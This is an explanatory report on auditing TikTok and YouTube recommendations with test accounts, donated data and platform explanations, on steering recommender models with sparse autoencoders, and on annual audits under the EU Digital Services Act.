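The researchers then cloned the trained account. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about the account's viewing, altered them to look as if they came from new accounts, and sent them again. In a separate check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than accounts with no history. Cloning lets researchers give several accounts the same viewing history and then change only what each one does next.

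In a first experiment on cooking, each group had two clones, and each clone scrolled through another 200 videos.

| What the clones did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in their feeds |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

Pressing the button reduced the proportion to a level the researchers could not distinguish from the baseline. But TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, so many users may not know it exists.

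Some of these differences could be noise, because TikTok does not show identical accounts the same videos. The skipping and "Not Interested" groups saw 400 videos each, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.2 percentage points between them, by the same calculation as for the randomised test in the first section. The observed gap was 11.25 points, about five times as large.

The calculation assumes that each video is an independent draw, which isn't quite true, since watching one cooking video tends to bring more. Repeating the experiment with fresh accounts is a better check, and Kaplan and colleagues did so five times for each topic. The button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no significant difference.

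Finally, some accounts went back to watching the topic. Among those that had only skipped it, the topic returned significantly in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It returned less often for accounts that had used the button. The researchers call this return a relapse. It may be what a user wants if they start watching recipes again, since they have probably regained an interest in them, but it is a problem for someone trying to stop gambling who watches betting videos for one evening.

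Researchers can also vary who the user appears to be. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) compared the comments under videos shown to youth and adult accounts. Median toxicity was about 0.03 in both groups, far below the 0.5 to 0.7 threshold usually used to label a comment toxic. TikTok may not filter comments more strictly for teenagers, or there may have been too few toxic comments for a stricter filter to make a difference.

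### When the platform ignores a test account

A test account is useful only if the platform treats it like an ordinary user's account. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers connected their accounts through US residential internet addresses and matched each account's language and time zone to its location. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers trained 25 accounts on political videos, then checked each account's feed to see whether TikTok had inferred its political leaning. They retrained the accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again. This is sensible for studying users whose politics TikTok has inferred, but the results don't apply to other users.

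In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers ran tests and then examined data obtained under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The data suggested that TikTok's recommender may have disregarded explicit actions, such as likes, in some of the tests. A test that finds no effect from liking videos may therefore mean that likes don't matter, or that TikTok did not count that account's likes.

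### Viewing records from real users

Donated records avoid this problem because they come from accounts the platform already treats as human. European users can request a copy of the data a platform holds about them and give it to researchers. The records can cover months of ordinary use, including the odd changes of interest that a script leaves out.

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used donated records to estimate how much of a TikTok feed they could trace to a user's earlier behaviour. They labelled each recommendation "exploitation" if it seemed to follow from the user's known interests and "exploration" if it did not. They concluded that TikTok exploited known interests in 30% to 50% of videos.

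This kind of estimate needs a baseline too, because a video can match someone's interests by chance. Suppose 40% of a football fan's feed resembles videos the fan liked before, but 15% of a random selection would too. If e is the share that TikTok chose because of the fan's interests, then e + 0.15 × (1 − e) = 0.40, so e is about 29%. Vombatkere and colleagues also ran automated accounts for comparison.

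TikTok may also have chosen the remaining 50% to 70% of videos for the individual user. It may have picked some because similar users liked them, which a researcher with one person's history cannot see, and some to learn whether the user would watch them. People who donate data may also differ from other users, and researchers did not assign their behaviour at random. If people who like many videos have more personalised feeds, the likes may be the cause, or these people may use TikTok more.

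### Testing TikTok's own explanations

TikTok has a tool that gives users reasons for a video recommendation, such as "This video is popular in your country". In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts to collect a large set of videos and their explanations. They compared each explanation with the video's metadata and the account's activity. Automated accounts work well for this because the researchers know their entire history, whereas real users may forget some of what they did.

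Many explanations could not have been true. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of its recommended videos. The explanations also always included some reasons that were not specific to the user.

TikTok's engineers may still have known why those videos appeared. The software that writes explanations may be separate from the ranking models and choose from a short list of phrases, using "commented" loosely for any sign of interest. In that case, the engineers could have an accurate account of the ranking that users never see. But the ranking model itself may have received a false record that the account had commented, and then the error would affect the recommendations too. Only TikTok could find out which happened, by checking the inputs it logged for one of those videos.

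The errors show that TikTok had no effective check of its explanations against the user's history. A simple check would keep TikTok from giving comments as a reason when an account has made none, but it would catch only impossible explanations. Once someone has commented on one cooking video, "You commented on similar videos" becomes a possible reason for every later cooking video, whether or not the comment affected the ranking.

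False explanations can also mislead anyone who checks the platform. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond the Checkbox* that an auditor may judge a platform's compliance from inaccurate information that the platform itself supplied.

### What YouTube's buttons do

YouTube gives users several ways to reject recommendations. Ricks and McCrosky tested them in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, using data on about 568 million recommended videos that 22,722 volunteers shared through a browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube, which sent a different signal depending on the volunteer's test group and did nothing in a control group (Popular Science, *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*).

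The control group makes this a strong design. People who reject a video probably also stop watching others like it, and that change alone may affect what YouTube recommends. But people in every group pressed the same button for the same reason, so a difference between the groups must come from the signal or from chance.

Engadget gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented. The last column assumes that the control group received 100 of them.

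| Signal sent to YouTube | Prevented | Still shown |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

YouTube's spokesperson Elena Hernandez replied that the report "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work", according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube's 'Dislike' Button Doesn't Do What You Think* (2022). She said viewers could block a video or channel from future recommendations. Her defence is fair for the channel button, since YouTube does not promise that it will remove similar videos from other channels. It is weaker for "Not interested", which a user would reasonably expect to remove more than one unwanted video in nine.

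YouTube could probably make these buttons much more effective without understanding its models any better, for instance by filtering out videos that closely resemble a rejected one. The weak effects are therefore better evidence that YouTube gave the clicks little weight than that it couldn't control its recommendations.

In Kaplan and colleagues' first experiment, TikTok's "Not Interested" button cut cooking videos by 70% compared with skipping. That is a far larger effect than Mozilla found for YouTube's button, but the two results don't show which button works better because the buttons were used differently. Kaplan and colleagues had their accounts press the button on every cooking video they saw, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and pressed the button when they felt like it.

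### Separating YouTube's influence from the user's choices

A person who watches many far-right videos on YouTube may be following its recommendations or seeking those videos out. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real people (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023).

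They took the histories from a panel of 87,988 US desktop users. For each chosen person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube would infer the same interests for all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always played the first recommendation in the sidebar, the third chose at random from the sidebar, and the fourth chose at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel and calculated

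preference = score of what the person watched − score of what the rule selected

On their scale, 0 is the centre, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. If the videos a person chooses average 0.20 and the top sidebar recommendations average 0.12, the preference is the difference, 0.08. YouTube's recommendations would then be more moderate than the person's own choices.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found roughly this. The differences were small for people who mostly watched centrist videos and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. The sample included 93 histories with heavy far-right viewing and 32 centrist ones. Only 1.12% of the histories in the panel were far-right, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two.

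A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when accounts with a far-right viewing history switch to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

The weakness of the main comparison is that a real person's viewing history does not reflect only their preferences. YouTube had probably recommended some of those videos, and earlier recommendations may have introduced the person to channels they later sought out on their own. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar problem on X, where switching ranking off did not undo its effects. The YouTube experiment measures the effect of recommendations over the next 60 videos on someone YouTube may already have influenced for years.

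The accounts also packed months of viewing into two or three days, and the study did not cover phones. Its results apply only to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender and claimed to have cut the time people spent watching "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Outsiders can no longer test the earlier version.

### Why studies of extreme content disagree

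Earlier audits, in which bots or people followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, found that the recommendations were ideologically biased. Studies of real people's viewing records found that, on average, they did not watch more radical videos over time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that neither method could isolate YouTube's influence. In the example above, the three designs would produce different results for the same person.

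| Design | What researchers observe | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bot follows recommendations | 0.12 | YouTube recommends right-wing videos |
| Viewing records | 0.20 | This person watches far-right videos |
| Both, with the same starting history | 0.12 and 0.20 | YouTube recommends less extreme videos than this person chooses |

All three conclusions are correct. Someone who wants YouTube to recommend no partisan videos has reason to care about the first, even if the third suggests that YouTube isn't making that person more extreme.

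The results also depend on how the test accounts behave. A bot that watches only extreme videos may have a more extreme history than any real user. Le (2025) uses software on TikTok that learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking a video, steer the feed towards a chosen topic. This is a good test of how far someone could push the feed, but a poor guide to what an ordinary user sees.

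Studies of TikTok also differ in what they count as a harmful pattern. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok showed vulnerable users content related to eating disorders within minutes of their creating an account. In *ClipMind*, Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) studied accounts with interests in war and mental health and found no evidence of "rabbit holes" of extreme content. The topics differ, but even on a single topic, a feed that showed a harmful video in its first few minutes would pass a test for rabbit holes if it did not become more extreme later.

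### TikTok before the 2024 US election

The largest of the recent audits, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), reported 323 experiments with automated accounts. Each week for 27 weeks, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The team also describes the work in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

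Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on the Republican accounts.

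The researchers matched the two sets of training channels by followers and likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to politicians in office. TikTok may therefore have responded partly to the style of the videos. The team discarded 244 of its 567 attempted runs, some because phones lost their connection or TikTok identified the accounts as bots. These losses would bias the results only if they affected the two sides differently or fell in weeks when the feed was unusual. The team also lost all its Texas accounts for part of July and August.

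The team built 48 statistical models, and in each one, differences in likes, comments, shares and follower counts failed to fully explain the tilt. But TikTok also has private data, such as how long each person watches a video. If Democrats tended to watch attacks on their own party to the end, perhaps in annoyance, while Republicans skipped attacks on theirs, a system that predicts watch time would learn to show Democrats more of these attacks, even if no engineer intended it and both kinds of video had the same number of likes. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the tilt came from deliberate design, from the way the system responds to what people post and watch, or from both.

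They also surveyed 1,008 US TikTok users. Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their own side. The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because people do not notice and remember political videos impartially.

### How quickly the results go out of date

An audit describes the system that was running when the test accounts were active. A 2022 study by Boeker and Urman found that following accounts and watch time had the greatest influence on a TikTok feed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes an attempt to repeat earlier work on these influences three years later. Watching a video now had the strongest effect, especially if the account watched for longer or more than once. Following an account did not seem to work on TikTok's website, even for accounts that were not bots. Small changes to the tests,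 such as slightly different topics or more frequent actions, also altered the results.

The repeat took about nine person-months, which helps explain why researchers rarely repeat such tests. Solarova and colleagues still cited the 34% figure for false explanations in 2026, two years after its publication, though TikTok could have corrected the fault in the meantime.

Some findings may also have been specific to TikTok's website. Most earlier TikTok audits used the website because it is easier to automate, although about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices and the website until recently lacked many of the app's features. Kaplan and colleagues found that app accounts that watched videos on a topic soon received many more of them, which supports the view that watching is important to what the app recommends.

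TikTok's change of ownership in the United States is a clearer reason to repeat old tests. In January 2026, its Chinese owner, ByteDance, transferred control of the app's US operations and user data to a joint venture in which it holds 19.9%, according to CNA's *US senator presses TikTok US joint venture and Oracle on user data*. The announcement on the investment firm Silver Lake's website said the venture would "retrain, test, and update" the recommender on US user data. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said in a legal opinion dated 16 July 2026 that the venture had revised the algorithm.

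So the US recommender has changed, but it is unclear how much, or whether the retraining is complete. The Justice Department was deciding whether federal employees could use TikTok on government devices, not evaluating its recommendations. In May, Senator Ed Markey had asked the venture and Oracle, which hosts the system, how they were preventing foreign manipulation of the algorithm. By then, ByteDance had disclosed few details of the deal.

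The 2024 election audit therefore describes a US feed that has since changed. The partisan tilt may have disappeared, grown or stayed the same. Repeating the experiment now would show how the new feed behaves, but any difference from the 2024 results could come from the end of the election campaign or changes in what people post. A better test would compare US accounts with matched accounts in a country where ByteDance still runs the feed, before and after the retraining. If the share of cooking videos shown to trained accounts fell from 40% to 30% in the US and stayed at 40% elsewhere, the retraining would be a likely cause. Researchers can run this test only if they have comparable data from before the change.

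That is one argument for continuous testing. KInIT, the Slovak institute behind the repeat study, recommends it in *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, along with more realistic accounts and tests across several platforms. But the platforms can make such testing harder. TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November 2024, which ended the election team's data collection.

### What outsiders need the company for

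Outside researchers can establish how a feed responds to a certain kind of account doing certain things at a certain time, which is enough to show that a button has little effect or that an explanation is false. They can sometimes run such tests with real users too, as Mozilla did by changing what its volunteers' browsers sent to YouTube.

To explain the political tilt on TikTok, someone would need the company's records of the predictions behind individual recommendations, and ideally a way to change those predictions. TikTok could run a randomised test that lowers the importance of watch time, like the test Twitter could have run on replies. Outsiders can vary what their own accounts watch, but not how TikTok uses that information.

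Outside researchers would also need the company's data to estimate effects on all users. Suppose pressing "Not Interested" on every unwanted video removes 70% of a topic, but only 2% of the people who are tired of that topic find the button. If those 2% would otherwise see as much of the topic as the others, the button removes only 1.4% of the unwanted videos across the whole group. Kaplan and colleagues could estimate the 70% figure from a few dozen accounts. TikTok can count how many people press the button, and could survey a random sample of users to find out how many wanted to. Auditors with access to internal records, such as KPMG at TikTok and EY at YouTube, could ask for those figures.

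## Looking inside recommender models with sparse autoencoders

Engineers at TikTok and YouTube, unlike outside researchers, have access to the ranking network itself. They can record every number it computes to make a recommendation, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make such numbers readable with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite them as a longer list in which most entries are zero. If one entry tracked science fiction or angry arguments, an operator could monitor it and perhaps turn it down. Nearly all the published tests use films, music or shopping rather than social media feeds.

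### Why a single internal number means little

Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a list of numbers. They score an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, much as X does to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. If a user's list is (2, 0) and a film's is (1, 1), the score is 2. Rotating both lists by 45 degrees changes the user's to (1.41, 1.41) and the film's to (0, 1.41), but the score is still 2. Training rewards only accurate scores, so it doesn't tie the first number to a particular taste.

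Another cause is limited space. A network with 64 internal numbers may have to represent hundreds of genres, periods and film series, so each number helps represent several of them. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

### Encoding, decoding and the training loss

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, use the standard form of the method:

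h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

In the first line, the encoder turns x, a list of n internal numbers, into h, a list of m features, where m is usually much larger than n. W is an m × n table of weights, b is a list of m constants, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. In the second line, the decoder uses its own weights W′ and constants b′ to turn h into x̂, a reconstruction of x.

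The loss combines the sum of the squared errors in the rebuilt list, ‖x − x̂‖², with the sum of the feature values, ‖h‖₁. The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes large feature values. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the loss small, without changing the recommender. Some versions instead keep the k largest features and set the rest to zero.

In an invented example, a film recommender has two internal numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with b and b′ at zero. A science fiction fan has x = (1.6, 1.2).

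| Feature | Encoder weights | Result before ReLU | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.8, 0.6 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Romance | −0.8, 0.6 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Comedy | 0, −1 | −1.20 | 0 |

Only one feature is active. If the decoder uses the same weights, it rebuilds 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which matches the original exactly. A romance fan might have x = (−1.6, 1.2). The second internal number is 1.2 for both people, so you can't tell their tastes apart from that number alone.

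An operator steers the recommender by changing a feature before decoding. Raising science fiction from 2 to 5 gives (4.0, 3.0), which the rest of the network uses in place of the original list. The autoencoder never receives genre names, so people have to label the features afterwards, and they may get the labels wrong.

### The main experiments

The earliest of these studies, *Interpret the Internal States of Recommendation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), presented its method as suitable for many kinds of recommender. Later work has focused on whether changing the features changes the recommendations. Klenitskiy and colleagues studied models that predict a user's next film or song from the sequence of earlier ones. In *From Knots to Knobs* (2026), Spišák, Peška and colleagues studied collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's choices from those of people with similar histories.

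In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) tried to reduce popularity bias, the tendency to recommend a few popular items too often. They extended the method to beer and restaurant reviews in *From Insight to Intervention* (2026). In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) looked for features that each follow a single concept in clothing purchases.

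| Study | Data and model | Source of the labels | Effect of changing features | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | MovieLens-20M (films) and Music4All (songs); GPTRec and BERT4Rec | Correlation with genre | Share of the genre rose or fell steadily | Mostly under 10% for moderate changes |
| Spišák and colleagues | MovieLens-25M and Million Song Dataset; ELSA and MultVAE | Tags written by users | More films with the chosen tag in ELSA; mixed in MultVAE | About 6% in ELSA from rebuilding alone, with 32 active features |
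| Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025 | MovieLens-1M and Last.fm; SASRec | Invented users with popular or obscure tastes | More even exposure of items | About 5% on films with every feature changed |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Amazon Fashion; matrix factorisation | A language model's reading of top products | Women's products moved about one percentage point | No comparison with the original model |

Accuracy here mostly means NDCG, a score that is higher when the items a user chose appear near the top of the list. It is an awkward measure of steering because a user who asks for something new may be happier with a list that matches their past less closely.

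### Turning a feature up or down

The clearest effects are the ones Klenitskiy and colleagues found for genres. One user's list was mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 brought in several science fiction films, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them. Many of the new films were also action films or thrillers, so the user's tastes still affected the list. For a user whose list was all science fiction, setting the feature to 0 removed some of the films and setting it to −2 removed them all.

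These settings are partly artificial, since 5 is higher than almost any value in the data and the encoder can never produce −2. Settings between −2 and 2 usually reduced accuracy by less than 10%, but settings above 5 or below −5 could reduce it much more.

Spišák and colleagues blend the chosen feature into the user's profile:

new profile = (1 − α) × old profile + α × chosen feature

If a profile is 60% musicals and 40% film noir, an α of 0.15 changes it to 51% musicals, 34% film noir and 15% the new theme. In one demonstration with that setting, boosting the feature for the director David Lynch brought *Mulholland Drive* into the list of a user who liked classic Hollywood films.

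The design of their wider test favoured steering. For each user, the researchers chose the tag that stood out most in a hidden part of that user's history and steered towards it, which pushes people towards films they did go on to choose. A live system could not identify the right direction unless the user asked for it.

The fashion experiment had a much smaller effect. Alfasi and colleagues multiplied six features associated with women's products by 1.5, and the share of women's products in the recommendations rose from 53% to 54%. Halving the features lowered the share to 52%. With 50 recommendations per user, a change of one percentage point is half a product per user, and the main test included only 50 users.

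### Whether the labels hold

Klenitskiy and colleagues matched each genre with the feature that correlated with it most strongly. For GPTRec on films, the average correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best individual activations in the model. The correlation was 0.71 for horror but only 0.29 for crime. Testing on recent users whose data was not used for training was a good check, but those users chose from the same catalogue of films. Most posts in a feed are new, so feature labels for a feed-ranking model would have to work on content that did not exist when someone assigned them.

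Choosing the best match also assigns a feature to every genre, even when none fits. In BERT4Rec, the best feature for westerns had a correlation of only 0.16. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model recommended many more war films but almost no additional westerns. Steering with a feature was therefore also a useful way to test its label.

Spišák and colleagues found a similar problem with tags. One feature was the best match for Ralph Fiennes, Anthony Hopkins, Edward Norton, the FBI and Hannibal Lecter, so turning it up for a fan of Fiennes might also bring in films about Lecter. In MultVAE, one labelling method matched so many tags to the same features that steering failed completely. A second method partly fixed this.

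Alfasi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, name each feature based on the 25 products that activated it most. They allowed it to answer "No clear concept" only if it could find no stable theme. The first 22 of the 50 features got broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which give a reader very little information about products in a fashion shop.

Ahmadov and Mansoury avoided names and used controlled inputs instead. In their 2026 paper, they invented users who chose only from the most popular 10% of items and others who chose only from the least popular 10%. They then compared each feature's average value for the two groups:

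d = (average for popular tastes − average for obscure tastes) / typical spread within the groups

If a feature averages 3 for the first group and 1 for the second, with a spread of 1 in each, d is 2. The real users who most strongly activated the top popularity feature tended to choose popular items. That supports the label, although this check used only ten users per feature. An operator could test for other biases in the same way if it could invent suitable users.

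### Side effects

Changing one feature usually changes the recommendations in other ways too. In the two-number example, raising science fiction from 2 to 5 also lowers the score of a typical romance, whose list is (−0.8, 0.6), from −0.56 to −1.4. Two numbers allow only two directions at right angles to each other, so three features must overlap. The 2,048 features that Klenitskiy and colleagues extracted from 64 numbers must overlap too.

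The experiments showed overlaps between genres. Raising the fantasy feature brought in more adventure films, and raising the children's feature reduced drama, thrillers and crime. Strongly suppressing a genre also made the recommendations less accurate and less varied, because unrelated genres took its place.

This matters little on a film service, but in a feed, turning down a feature for angry arguments might also push down posts about protests. Some Facebook employees had feared that cutting the weight of the angry emoji would do the same. An operator would need to measure such effects on topics it had not meant to change.

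### What the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder tends to need too many features for a person to interpret if it is to reconstruct a recommender's activations perfectly, but limiting it to very few loses part of what the recommender learned. Klenitskiy and colleagues measured this loss by putting the reconstructed activations back into GPTRec without steering it.

| λ | Average active features | Variation preserved | NDCG |
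|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 137 | 100% | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 102 | 96% | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 85% | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 68% | 0.087 |

The researchers chose a λ of 0.1, which gave the strongest match between features and genres. But at that setting the average description has 102 active features, more than the 64 numbers it replaces. A person could read a description with nine active features, but the setting that produces one reduces the model's accuracy by 13%. That 13% is an average, so the loss could be larger for people with unusual tastes.

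An operator can avoid most of this loss by keeping the original numbers and adding only the change it wants, as Klenitskiy and colleagues did in one comparison. This preserves the recommender's accuracy better, but anything the features don't describe can still affect the ranking.

Some recommenders are also harder to reconstruct from sparse features than others. Spišák and colleagues preserved 94% of ELSA's accuracy with 32 active features, or 97% with a different training loss, but MultVAE lost much more accuracy. In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues note that a recommender depends on the match between separate lists of numbers for users and items. They therefore train the autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as those numbers.

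A feature labeled with a concept can miss many examples of it. The science fiction feature was active for 87% of the science fiction films in users' histories, but the best action feature was active for only 44% of the action films. An operator using the action feature to detect action films would miss more than half of them. Even so, turning that feature far down removed nearly all action films from the recommendations, so a feature that detects a concept poorly can still be useful for correcting recommendations.

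### Objections from research on language models

Researchers who study language models have found that longer feature lists can become harder to interpret. Alfasi and colleagues name three problems. A general concept may split into several narrow features. A narrow feature may absorb some of a general feature's cases, leaving the general one inactive when it should be active. A single feature may also combine concepts that often occur together.

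Film recommenders may have these problems too. Klenitskiy and colleagues found a feature for the *Star Wars* series and separate ones for Episode I and Episode IV. If these features activated for those films in place of the general science fiction feature, someone monitoring only the general feature would miss some of the most popular science fiction.

One attempt to reduce absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder. Alfasi and colleagues trained theirs to rebuild the model's internal numbers from the first 5 features alone, then from the first 10, and so on up to 50. The early features have to stay general because they must work without the later ones. This has reduced absorption in language models. In the fashion data the early features were general, but the study compared the Matryoshka autoencoder with an ordinary one on recommendation quality, not absorption, so it is unclear whether the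 method reduces absorption there.

Cynthia Rudin's objection to explanations added after a model is built also applies to autoencoders, since an autoencoder is a second model that only approximates the first. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative closer to what she wants. They trained ELSA to use sparse lists from the start. With about one kilobyte of storage per item, this reduced accuracy by at most 0.5% on three public datasets, while adding an autoencoder afterwards reduced it by 9% to 14%. The sparse lists grouped books into recognisable sets such as detective fiction and children's classics, but the researchers judged these groups by inspection, on only one dataset.

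### Whether a simpler adjustment would do

An operator that already has genre labels can find a direction for science fiction with logistic regression, a standard method that learns to separate labelled examples. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared this with their autoencoder and found that the regression's directions matched the genres much better, with an average correlation of 0.70. For steering, the two methods did about equally well on science fiction, action and fantasy. The regression was better for children's films and the autoencoder for westerns.

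A sparse autoencoder adds little if the operator knows what it wants to control and has labelled examples. But it can also reveal patterns the operator hadn't thought to look for. Klenitskiy and colleagues found features for Japanese animation, films from the 1980s and films not in English, even though the recommender had been given only viewing sequences.

The operator could also leave the network alone and adjust the final scores. One rule that Ahmadov and Mansoury tested divides each score by 1 + αρ, where ρ is the item's popularity relative to the most popular item. With α = 0.5, the most popular film drops from 0.90 to 0.60, while an obscure film with a ρ of 0.1 drops from 0.70 to 0.67 and now ranks higher. This rule is easy to understand, but like other methods of its kind, it can only reorder items the system has already selected, as Spišák and colleagues note. Steering can also change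 which items the system selects.

In the 2026 paper, steering spread exposure more evenly than the simpler methods at similar accuracy on films and beers. On Yelp's restaurant reviews, two simpler methods spread exposure more evenly than steering but lost more accuracy. The researchers tried up to 405 combinations of settings for steering and eight for the division rule, so steering had more chances to do well.

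Random changes are another useful comparison. The 2025 paper tested them on films by adding random noise to the features. It measured exposure with the Gini index, which is 0 when the system recommends every item equally often.

| Features changed | NDCG, steering | Gini, steering | NDCG, noise | Gini, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.749 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
| 1,024 | 0.117 | 0.747 | 0.112 | 0.739 |
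| 2,048 | 0.117 | 0.732 | 0.113 | 0.738 |
| 4,096 (all) | 0.111 | 0.668 | 0.111 | 0.739 |

Changing the 1,024 features most closely linked to popularity barely affected exposure. Adding noise had a slightly larger effect, but it also reduced accuracy. Steering clearly outperformed noise only when it changed most or all of the features. These results support the method reasonably well, but they are weak evidence that a few readable features control popularity.

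The later paper includes a stricter test that applies the same adjustments to randomly chosen features. Steering only the features with d above 1.5 or below −1.5 lowered the Gini index on films to 0.675, compared with 0.743 for random features. On Yelp the figures were 0.825 and 0.823, so selecting features by d made no useful difference there.

### From film ratings to a large feed

These experiments are small by the standards of a large platform. GPTRec and BERT4Rec each had three layers, with 64 numbers in each layer's output. The largest dataset by number of users, Amazon Fashion, had about 1.1 million users. Twitter's chronological control group, which was 1% of its users, had nearly twice that many people active on a typical day.

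Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to very large language models, so size may not be the main obstacle to using them on feeds. A platform has to interpret new posts as they arrive, whereas films have stable genres and viewers' tags. X's transformer predicts many actions, from likes to blocks, and a feature that raises the predicted probability of one may lower that of another. Platforms also retrain their models, after which someone would have to check the old labels and perhaps fit a new autoencoder.

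No large platform appears to have reported using sparse autoencoders to explain or steer its live recommendations, though companies may use them privately. The closest published work to commercial use is probably on ELSA, which Vančura and colleagues describe as widely deployed in industry. Some of them work or have worked at Recombee, a recommendation company in Prague. But they tested their sparse version on past data, and such gains do not always appear in tests with real users.

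A platform could run a randomised test of whether steering the network from inside works better than adjusting its final scores. It could first identify a feature that appears to respond to angry arguments in one month's posts, then check whether it does so in the next month's. It could then turn that feature down for one group of users and change random features by the same amount for a second. For a third group, it could lower the final scores of posts that an ordinary classifier marks as angry. A fourth group would keep the existing feed. If the first group saw no fewer angry arguments than the third, or lost more of the posts it valued, the platform would have little reason to steer the network from inside.

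## Yearly audits under the EU Digital Services Act

A platform can measure how its feed affects users by comparing randomly chosen groups, but it decides what to test and whether to publish the results. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes away some of that choice. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks every year and to pay an outside firm to audit their compliance. The European Commission, which supervises these services, had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, according to Erkul Dayanc's *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (2026).

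### Four duties on recommender systems

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | State in its terms and conditions the main parameters that determine what users see, and let users switch between any ranking options it offers |
| 38 | Offer at least one ranking option that does not use profiling |
| 34 | Assess the risks of its service every year, including those from its recommender system |
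| 35 | Take effective measures to reduce those risks |

Profiling means using personal data to infer things about someone, such as their interests. A newest-first feed is one way to comply with Article 38.

An auditor can check much of Articles 27 and 38 by opening the app. Articles 34 and 35 are far vaguer. The risks they cover include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and users' well-being, and the law sets no benchmark for how much risk is too much. Platforms must also assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. At least three auditors in the first round recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but they did not say that a platform should have assessed a particular feature, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

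The four articles are mostly about the second level of understanding, behaviour in aggregate. None of them requires a platform to explain how its neural network calculated a score.

### How an audit works

Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits, which platforms published in late 2024.

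First-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than past financial accounts. Under it, auditors inspect records and code, watch staff carry out procedures, question them, ask third parties for confirmation, and repeat procedures themselves. They must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high confidence but not certainty.

These methods work well for, for example, a rule that two people must approve every payment above £10,000. An auditor can pick 50 payments from across the year and look for two signatures on each. The methods are harder to apply to a "Not interested" button. The auditor can confirm that the button exists and that the software records each click, but neither fact shows how many similar videos the user sees afterwards.

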